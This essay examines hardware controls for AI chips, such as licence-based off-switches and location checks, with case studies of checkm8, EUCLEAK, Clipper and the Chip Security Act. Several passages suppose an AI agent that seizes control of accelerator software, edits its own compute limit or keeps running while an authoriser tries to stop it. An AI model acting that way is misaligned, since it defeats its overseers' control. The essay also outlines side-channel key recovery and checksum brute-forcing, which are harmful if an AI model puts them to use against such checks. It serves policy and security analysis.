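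A firmware update cannot change read-only memory, so the only fix was to replace the phone. The security company Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to a phone with an A12 chip or later in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), posted the same day. Apple was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8.

The newer phones had an unrepairable flaw too. In June 2026 researchers at Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit that works on the A12 and A13 chips. According to MacRumors (2026), the exploit sends a particular sequence of unusually small packets to the chip's USB controller during startup. Every model that Trail of Bits had listed as safe in 2019 has one of these two chips. Apple corrected the hardware in the A14 and later chips. PhoneArena's *Two more legacy iPhone processors are affected by latest variation of Apple* gives the same remedy as before,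 a newer phone.

Neither flaw has been a disaster for ordinary users. MITRE's *CVE-2019-8900*, the public record of checkm8, explains that an attacker must connect the phone to a computer and put it into a special update mode. Restarting the phone removes any changes, and the attacker still cannot read data guarded by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. These limits would help much less on an AI chip whose owner wants to defeat the check, because the owner already has the chip and can repeat the attack after every restart.

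### Infineon's security chips

A security key is a small device that proves who someone is when they log in. Many of Yubico's keys use a chip from the German manufacturer Infineon to sign messages with ECDSA. On 3 September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to extract the secret signing key from one of these devices.

For each ECDSA signature (r, s), the chip picks a new secret number k and computes s like this:

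s = (h + r × d) / k

Here h is the digest of the message and d is the secret key. All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed large number, so dividing by k takes a special procedure. Infineon's version of that procedure took slightly different times for different values of k. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions, worked out k from the timing and then solved for the key:

d = (s × k − h) / r

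The attack takes a few minutes with the device and then about 24 hours of computing. Roche expected more engineering to cut the computing time to under an hour. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest levels. Comparing the chip's outputs with the standard could not have revealed the flaw, because every signature was correct. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group later set out to reproduce the attack.

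| Flaw | Made public | Devices affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkm8 | September 2019 | iPhone 4S to iPhone X | A newer phone |
| usbliter8 | June 2026 | iPhone XS to the iPhone 11 series | A newer phone |
| EUCLEAK, in Yubico's keys | September 2024 | YubiKey 5 and Security Key devices with firmware before 5.7 | A newer key, or a different signature algorithm for some uses |
| EUCLEAK, in Infineon's TPMs | September 2024 | TPMs that use Infineon's cryptographic library | Patched software |

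A TPM is a security chip that stores cryptographic keys and helps a computer start safely. Infineon's TPMs had the same flaw as Yubico's security keys, but Infineon could patch the TPMs' software. Germany's cybersecurity agency issued three new certificates for patched versions, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

The YubiKey flaw was also in software, and it was permanent only because Yubico bans firmware updates. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) defends the ban as the best way to keep keys secure, because an update could introduce new vulnerabilities. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* points out that the rival manufacturer Nitrokey allows updates. Yubico had been shipping keys with its own cryptographic library since May 2024, but it offered no general replacement programme for older ones. It advised customers to keep their keys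 in their possession and deregister any they lost. Both Yubico and Roche considered using a vulnerable key safer than using no key.

A leak like this would let someone forge a chip's attestations, as Yubico warns of its own keys. It would not threaten the blocks in an embedded off-switch, because they only verify signatures. Roche used signature verification to study Infineon's procedure because all its inputs are public.

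### How long replacement takes

Apple and Yubico already had corrected products on sale when these flaws became public, so a customer could buy one the same day. A chipmaker that learned of a flaw in its newest accelerator would first have to design and manufacture a replacement.

CNAS estimates that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure mechanisms for AI chips. Ansari cites the same researchers, Aarne and co-authors, as estimating that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use, which brings the total to between five and a half and eight years. Correcting one mistake in an existing design should take less development than building the first version, but data centres would still have to replace the chips.

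Replacement would also be expensive. Replacing 100,000 accelerators in a data centre would cost $3 billion, assuming a price of $30,000 each. Many owners would probably keep the flawed chips until they were due for replacement anyway, unless a regulator forced them to act sooner.

### What NIST advises for algorithms

Changing a cryptographic algorithm can take far longer than replacing a generation of chips. NIST standardised AES in 2001 to succeed an older cipher, Triple DES, but did not fully disallow Triple DES until 2024. SHA-1 is taking even longer. NIST recommends that everyone stop using it by the end of 2030, 25 years after researchers first showed that it was weak.

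Barker and colleagues explain that compatibility causes most of the delay. Two computers can communicate securely only if they share an algorithm, so operators keep the old one to avoid cutting anyone off. Compatibility is easier for a licence check on an AI chip, because only the chip and the authoriser have to use the same signature scheme. The authoriser could adopt a new scheme in a week, but a chip with the old one in its wiring could not switch.

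The guide recommends designing devices for such changes from the start, since this usually costs less than replacing them. If designers cannot make the hardware updatable, it advises them to choose "the best and most conservative variants" of each function, based on how long the device will be in use. One of its examples is the signature check a computer runs when it starts. The public key and the checking program are in permanent boot code, so the signature scheme has to remain secure as long as the computer is in use.

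A conservative design for an embedded off-switch would include signatures that can withstand a quantum computer, but these are much larger. An ordinary ECDSA signature takes 64 bytes, and one from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. A chip with 10,000 security blocks would therefore need about 24 megabytes of signatures at each renewal instead of 0.64. A data centre could easily handle the extra data, but each block would probably also need a larger circuit.

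Another option is to accept a message only if it has valid signatures from two different algorithms, so an attacker has to break both. The mixed blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* give a similar benefit. If someone broke ECDSA, the owner would not have to replace the chip immediately, although it would have less protection against other attacks.

Designers can also keep the update system especially secure and leave the rest repairable. Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* describes a TPM from 2022 that protects its firmware updates with an extra quantum-resistant check. If the standard algorithms failed, Infineon could still send the chip new ones. CNAS's proposed security module would also force owners to install the latest patches, something many SGX users probably never did.

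### Counting outstanding defects

A simple model shows how the speed of repair compares with the number of flaws. The average number of people in a hospital equals the number admitted each day times the average number of days they stay. The same formula, which queueing theorists call Little's law, works for defects:

average outstanding defects = defects per year × years to repair each one

A defect here is either a flaw in the check or a change to the rule that the check does not yet enforce. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

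| Version of the check | Flaws | Rule changes | Average outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4 a year × 0.05 years = 0.20 | 12 a year × 0.02 years = 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Silicon, with a rule that never changes | 0.02 a year × 5 years = 0.10 | None | 0.10 |
| Silicon, with a rule that changes monthly | 0.02 a year × 5 years = 0.10 | 12 a year × 5 years = 60 | About 60 |

In this example silicon has 200 times fewer flaws than software. Each flaw takes 100 times longer to repair, so the average number outstanding is only half as large. The advantage disappears if the rule changes even occasionally. With r rule changes a year, the two versions are equal when:

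0.10 + 5r = 0.20 + 0.02r

This gives r = 0.02, or one change in 50 years. AES has met that standard so far, but a compute threshold that needs revising every year or two would not meet it.

A design can avoid most of this problem by fixing only the signature check in silicon and putting the limit in a signed licence. The circuit still contributes 0.10, but the authoriser can change the limit within a week, so monthly changes add 0.24 instead of 60. The total of 0.34 is slightly better than the total for software. This design also prevents an AI agent that controls the machine from editing the limit, an advantage that the model does not include.

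The results depend heavily on how quickly software is repaired. The table assumes that repairing a flaw takes 18 days, but Intel asked for a year to prepare its microcode for Downfall. If every repair took a year, software would have 4.24 outstanding defects, far more than silicon with a stable rule.

The model also counts all defects equally. Sixty missed rule changes may amount to one rule that is five years out of date, which could be harmless or disastrous. An average of 0.10 flaws probably means that the check works perfectly for decades and then has a known flaw for five years, which gives attackers plenty of time to use it.

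### What AI-driven flaw finding changes

Unmitigated Risk discusses Dino Dai Zovi's suggestion that AI could make flaws 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit. Unnecessary attack surface would then be that much riskier to keep, so engineers should shrink the trusted computing base. The essay adds that an organisation could once put off this work for five years, but may now have six months.

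This argument favours small fixed circuits. The flaws AI finds in existing products were already there, and a large operating system contains many more undiscovered ones than a circuit of 40,000 transistors. If engineers have proved that a small circuit matches a correct specification, it may have no logical flaws left to find, however good the attacker's AI becomes. It could still have physical leaks like the one EUCLEAK describes.

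But any flaw that remains is hardest to fix in a fixed circuit, because the chip has to be replaced. Suppose AI helps people discover flaws ten times as fast in both versions of the check. The software then has 40 × 0.05 = 2 flaws outstanding on average, and the silicon has 0.2 × 5 = 1. If AI also makes software repairs ten times faster, the software figure falls back to 0.2, but the silicon figure stays at 1 because AI can't speed up replacing installed chips nearly as much.

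AI may also shorten the warning before an algorithm fails. Barker and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that sudden failures were rare and that most transitions had taken decades. Seven months later, Anthropic announced its model's attack on HAWK. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, so nobody had to replace any chips. A designer who builds a newer signature scheme into silicon should still allow for less warning than in the past.

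### Finding flaws before manufacture

Chipmakers can use the same AI tools before they make a chip, when correcting a mistake only means editing the design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools for this work and tests them on part of an AI accelerator.

Their example is NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. They examined the module that receives configuration requests and forwards them to the other parts of the accelerator. An automated system built on language models worked through these steps:

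1. It listed what needed protection, such as the data in each request and the connections to memory.
2. It looked for ways to attack them and noticed that the module accepted every request without checking who had sent it.
3. It planned five tests and wrote the code to run them.
4. A simulator ran the tests on the module's design.
5. The system suggested repairs, such as accepting a request only after an authorisation check.

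Each 50-bit request contains a 16-bit address, 32 bits of data and two bits for the request type, which leaves no room to identify the sender. In the simulation, the module forwarded 30 of the 31 test requests to other parts of the accelerator. The remaining request was for an unused address, so the module accepted it and sent it to a dummy destination.

All 30 violations come from one missing check. The missing check may not be a flaw in a finished product, because another part of the chip could block unauthorised requests before they reach this module, so Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the module. They did not compare the system with human engineers or measure how many flaws it missed.

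The example does show AI finding a check that the design lacked, which is harder than confirming that a circuit matches its specification. But language models can invent flaws or write tests that prove nothing, so Hasan and colleagues insist on confirming the models' output with simulations and formal proofs. A simulation covers only the cases someone runs, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Signature checks and counters are small and exact enough for such a proof.

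A proof covers only the property that engineers thought to state. A proof that Infineon's chips always produced valid signatures would not have ruled out EUCLEAK. Engineers would also have had to prove that signing time did not depend on the secret number k. CNAS recommends that the US government pay outsiders to attack the designs as well, starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips.

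### When the check wrongly refuses

A check can also fail by stopping work it should allow. In a large training run the chips exchange results constantly, so one stopped chip can hold up all the others. If a run uses 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, every hour of delay costs $40,000. The operator may also have to repeat any work done since it last saved the model.

The embedded off-switch is especially sensitive to such errors because it repeats the same check so often. If each of the 20,000 chips has 10,000 blocks and each block renews its licence twice a day, the blocks make 400 million checks a day. An error rate of one in a million would cause 400 false refusals a day, and the run would hardly progress. Reducing that to about one a month would require an error rate of roughly one in 12 billion.

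A designer could reduce the problem by letting a chip work around a few stopped blocks. If it could tolerate 100 stopped blocks out of 10,000, isolated errors would do no harm, and an attacker would still have to defeat 9,900. This would not help if all the blocks shared the same mistake. If a fault in the counter made every block reject its licence after three years of use, whole data centres could stop within days of one another, and no update could restart them.

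Correct circuits can also refuse legitimate work if the licences stop arriving. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, to give operators time to repair a broken network connection or bring licences in on a storage device. However, a longer licence also gives a thief more time to use a stolen chip. If the authoriser lost every copy of its signing key, the chips would stop permanently, because they could not accept a new public key. The paper therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places, but every backup is another copy that somebody could steal.

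Other fallbacks have similar drawbacks:

- **Override code:** a code that unlocks any chip would end an outage quickly, but a single leak would disable the check everywhere. AMD's microcode check failed in much the same way, because its processors all shared one key.
- **Grace period:** a chip could run for a few more days after its licence expired. If the period started again whenever the chip restarted, the owner could run it indefinitely by switching it off and on.
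- **Older algorithm:** a chip could accept an old signature scheme when the new one failed. Barker and colleagues warn of downgrade attacks, in which an attacker tricks a system into choosing its weakest option, and recommend removing old algorithms once they are disallowed. Nobody can remove one from a fixed circuit, although a designer could include a fuse that disables it.
- **Spare device:** Yubico advises customers to own a second key in case they lose the first. As heise online notes, two vulnerable keys give a thief two chances to steal one.

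RAND's licensing scheme has a more limited fallback, in which an unlicensed chip keeps 1% of its normal performance. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, that might be enough to keep an essential service running during an outage, but it might also be enough to run an AI agent that the authoriser was trying to stop.

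## Who would control the check, and who would trust it?

Whoever owns a processor controls its AES circuit. The owner chooses the key, and the circuit would keep working even if NIST and Intel closed. A licence check depends on whoever holds the private key that signs the licences. By refusing to sign, the holder can stop chips that other people have bought.

### Four possible key holders

The manufacturer is the easiest choice, because it already signs the firmware that its chips accept. Other industries have tried something similar. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that the machines had a remote lock, so the thieves could not start them after shipping them to Chechnya. But a chipmaker that decides on licences has a conflict of interest, because it could lose a customer whenever it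 refuses a licence. Its home government could also order it to refuse.

A government has no sales to lose and can enforce its decisions through inspectors and courts. But if it alone holds the key, foreign buyers have to trust it for as long as they use the chip, whoever wins the next election. A government that set up licensing to stop smuggling could later use the same circuit to withhold licences in a trade dispute.

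Several governments could share the key, so that none could issue a licence alone. This makes abuse harder, but it can also let one government block the others.

The last option is for the chip's owner to hold the key. This wouldn't constrain the owner, since a company's directors could still approve something dangerous, but some companies mainly want to constrain their own AI agents. Such a company could keep the key on a machine that the agents can't reach and require two employees to approve any change to what that machine signs. An agent that took over the software on the accelerators could not then renew their licences.

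Whoever holds the key will have to automate its use. In the earlier example of an embedded off-switch, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each need two licences per block every day. That is 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Servers have to apply whatever policy people set, and an attacker who controls those servers can sign licences without stealing the key.

### The Clipper chip

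The US government tried to give itself a role in other people's security hardware in 1993. The Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen if they had legal authority. A call worked as follows:

1. The two telephones agreed on an 80-bit key for the call, and their chips encrypted the speech with Skipjack, a classified cipher.
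2. The sending chip also transmitted a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". This held the call's key, encrypted under a key unique to that chip, along with the chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum. Another key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole field.
3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.
4. To listen, the police decrypted the field, read the serial number and asked for that chip's unique key.

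No single agency held the unique keys. The government divided each one into two parts:

chip's key = part 1 ⊕ part 2

NIST kept one part and an office of the Treasury kept the other. Neither part alone revealed anything about the key. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so the split offered little reassurance to people who distrusted the government as a whole.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could cheat the system. His paper *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* points out that the checksum has only 16 bits, so a random access field passes about once in 65,536 attempts. A prototype card from the same programme could test one field every 38 milliseconds, so finding one that passed would take about 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip would then accept the message, but the police would extract a useless key.

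The delay made the trick impractical for ordinary phone calls, because each call had a new key and needed a new search, but the trick was practical for email. A 64-bit checksum would have raised the average wait to about 22 billion years, but the designers had left room for only 16 bits, and nobody could lengthen the checksum in chips already made. Blaze had exploited a weak protocol around the Skipjack cipher without breaking the cipher itself. AMD's microcode check had the same kind of weakness.

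The chip also failed commercially. AT&T sold a Clipper device for office telephones at more than $1,000, and the government bought most of them. Private buyers could get encryption software such as PGP for free, and the government held no key to it. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone that US agencies could listen to. The government had given up on the chip by 1996, and the NSA published Skipjack's design two years later.

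### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main proposal now before Congress is much narrower than an off-switch. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described the original House version of the Chip Security Act, which would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to their products before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site.

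The Commerce Department would choose among these. It would have up to a year after the act became law to require a mechanism for advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to use techniques already feasible when the act took effect. This requirement seems to rule out a new fixed circuit, since CNAS expects adequately secure designs to take at least 18 months.

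| Measure | What it needs | New circuit in the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit at the buyer's site | Inspectors and a list of serial numbers | No |
| Company's statement of where its chips are | Inventory records | No |
| Location signal | Software, trusted servers and an identity key in the chip | Not for chips that already have such a key |
| Licence to operate, which the act does not require | Firmware, or a wired-in public key for stronger protection | Only for the stronger version |

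Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the count or move incriminating equipment out. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait and notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines.

The Semiconductor Industry Association questioned whether the bill was feasible in March 2026. Trade associations have also asked, before the law takes effect, for proof that the technology works at global scale. The bill's supporters answer that nobody can produce this proof without first deploying the technology.

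Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, described Nvidia's private view to *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's account of the interview, representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, said of the proposal in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster's recollection is weak evidence on its own, and building a location check is easier than building one that a smuggler can't fool.

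Nvidia's later actions make the account more believable. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. It has not announced when the requirement will start, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). So location checks can begin without any change to existing chips.

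### Where the bill stands

Lawmakers plan to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which by mid-October 2026 had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, who gave the last approval needed to add the chip measures, had not publicly backed them before 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

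Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before Scott's committee the same day. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Faisal reported on 4 December that negotiators expected to release the final text of the defence authorisation bill within days. Both chambers must still approve the bill and the president must sign it. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good if it stays in the bill.

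In 2025 Foster told Reuters about plans for rules that would stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Foster now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and somebody would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. That bill would make the question of who holds the key much more pressing than the Chip Security Act does.

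### Who should run the location servers?

The most detailed assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. The best combination is a central system that times signals to each chip, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspections alone would become too expensive as the number of chips grew.

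CSET concludes that such a system would have a significant but feasible cost, give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the system's shortcomings are serious and have received too little attention. One is precision, which Voltgrid News puts at about 20 miles at best, enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to identify a building. Light travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a tiny network delay affects the estimate.

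Chips also change hands, and confirming a chip's location is of little use if nobody knows where it is supposed to be. CSET therefore wants a single body to track each chip's intended location, even after several resales. It also recommends that an independent organisation run the servers, with certification from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. This would avoid the conflict of interest of Nvidia checking on its own customers.

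Having an organisation certified by the US government run the location server would reassure an American regulator who distrusts Nvidia more than a foreign customer who distrusts the US government. The risk to that customer is still limited, because the server can estimate a chip's location but cannot switch the chip off.

### Do chip mandates repeat Clipper's mistakes?

In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip as a warning against building secret access or remote shutdown into chips. His main objection was that such a mechanism creates a single point of failure that criminals and hostile states could exploit. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He accepted tools such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses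 to use them.

Experience with telephone networks supports part of this argument. US law requires telephone companies to make court-ordered wiretaps possible. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into several American companies and reached systems used for those wiretaps.

But the danger depends on what the outside party can do:

| Hardware | What the outside party can do | What a leaked secret would allow |
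|---|---|---|
| AES instructions | Nothing | No outside secret exists |
| Clipper chip | Decrypt the owner's calls | Listening to calls |
| Location check | Learn roughly where a chip is | False reports, if the chip's identity key leaks |
| Off-switch | Stop a chip by withholding licences | Running chips without permission |

Supporters of chip mandates can fairly answer that neither a location check nor a licence requires a key to the owner's data. If a thief stole the licensing key, smugglers could run chips they shouldn't have, but the thief could not use it to read anyone's files or stop a chip. To stop a chip, an attacker would have to block its licences, for example by taking the licensing servers offline until the chip's allowance ran out.

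Reber's argument therefore has little force against the Chip Security Act, which requires no kill switch and could be satisfied by inspections. It is much stronger against a mandatory operating licence, because a government that controlled licences for AI chips could shut down a foreign company's data centre. Clipper gave the government less power, letting it listen to a call but not disable the telephone.

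The market may also respond differently this time. Clipper's customers could use free software that did the same job, but buyers of the fastest accelerators have few alternatives. A mandate could therefore survive commercially for some years, while giving other countries a stronger reason to build their own chips.

### China's objections

Chinese officials were asking about hidden controls before Congress had passed any law on them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Reber's post appeared a few days later.

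In July 2026 China's government denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so its public concern about security may partly serve that policy.

The technical worry is still reasonable. If a chip contained a hidden circuit that stopped it on receiving one particular 128-bit message, a customer who tried a billion messages a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Ordinary testing can show that a chip works but can't rule out a hidden function. Removing every known tracking feature would also not be enough for a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer.

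Nvidia's promise also leaves out firmware updates. Its GPUs already accept firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the company could in principle release an update that limited them, or a government could order it to. Owners can refuse to install the update, which makes this less threatening than a licence that has to be renewed every day. But even a chip without a kill switch requires some trust in its maker.

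### Could open designs and shared keys earn trust?

FlexHEG's designers want to publish their design so that rival countries can examine it. AES is an encouraging precedent, because two Belgian cryptographers designed the cipher that NIST selected, and companies around the world now use it. But China has its own standard cipher, SM4, and requires Chinese algorithms in some official systems.

A published design can also hide a secret. In 2006 NIST standardised a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, whose specification included two constants that nobody had fully explained. The next year Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents implicated the NSA. Only the party that chose the constants could know whether the secret number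 existed, even though the full specification was public.

The public key in an off-switch has a matching secret key by design. A buyer could examine the circuit to learn what the holder of the secret key can do, and could dismantle a random sample of chips to help confirm that the factory followed the published design, but could not learn from either how the key holder will behave.

Sharing the key addresses this problem directly. With a method called a threshold signature, n parties each hold a share, and any t of them can sign together. But if chips need regular licences, a group can also stop them by refusing to take part. The smallest group that can do so has:

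n − t + 1 members

| Governments sharing the key | Needed to issue a licence | Needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

If the two governments were the United States and China and either could sign alone, each could license all of its own chips, and the check would restrain only people whom neither government had approved, such as smugglers. If both had to sign, each could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. The threat of retaliation might discourage them from doing this in peacetime, but in a crisis either might act first. With five governments and a majority rule, no single country would have a veto, but three allied governments could stop the chips of the other two.

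The internet's domain-name system, which turns names into network addresses, uses shared control. About four times a year, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, holds a ceremony to use its most important signing key. ICANN assigns seven volunteers from different countries to each of two secure sites, both in the United States. At least three of a site's volunteers must attend before ICANN staff can use the key there.

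Because 230,000 licences a second would be too many to sign by ceremony, governments could instead meet every few months to authorise temporary keys, which automated servers would use to sign the licences. Each chip would have to check two signatures, one on the temporary key and one on the licence. A compromised server could issue improper licences until its key expired.

An embedded off-switch would allow a simpler arrangement without a shared key. The manufacturer could wire one government's public key into half of the security blocks and the other government's into the rest. The chip would then need licences from both, and each government could keep its private key in its own country. But each would have to accept that a rival could stop the chips that its companies, and perhaps its armed forces, depend on.
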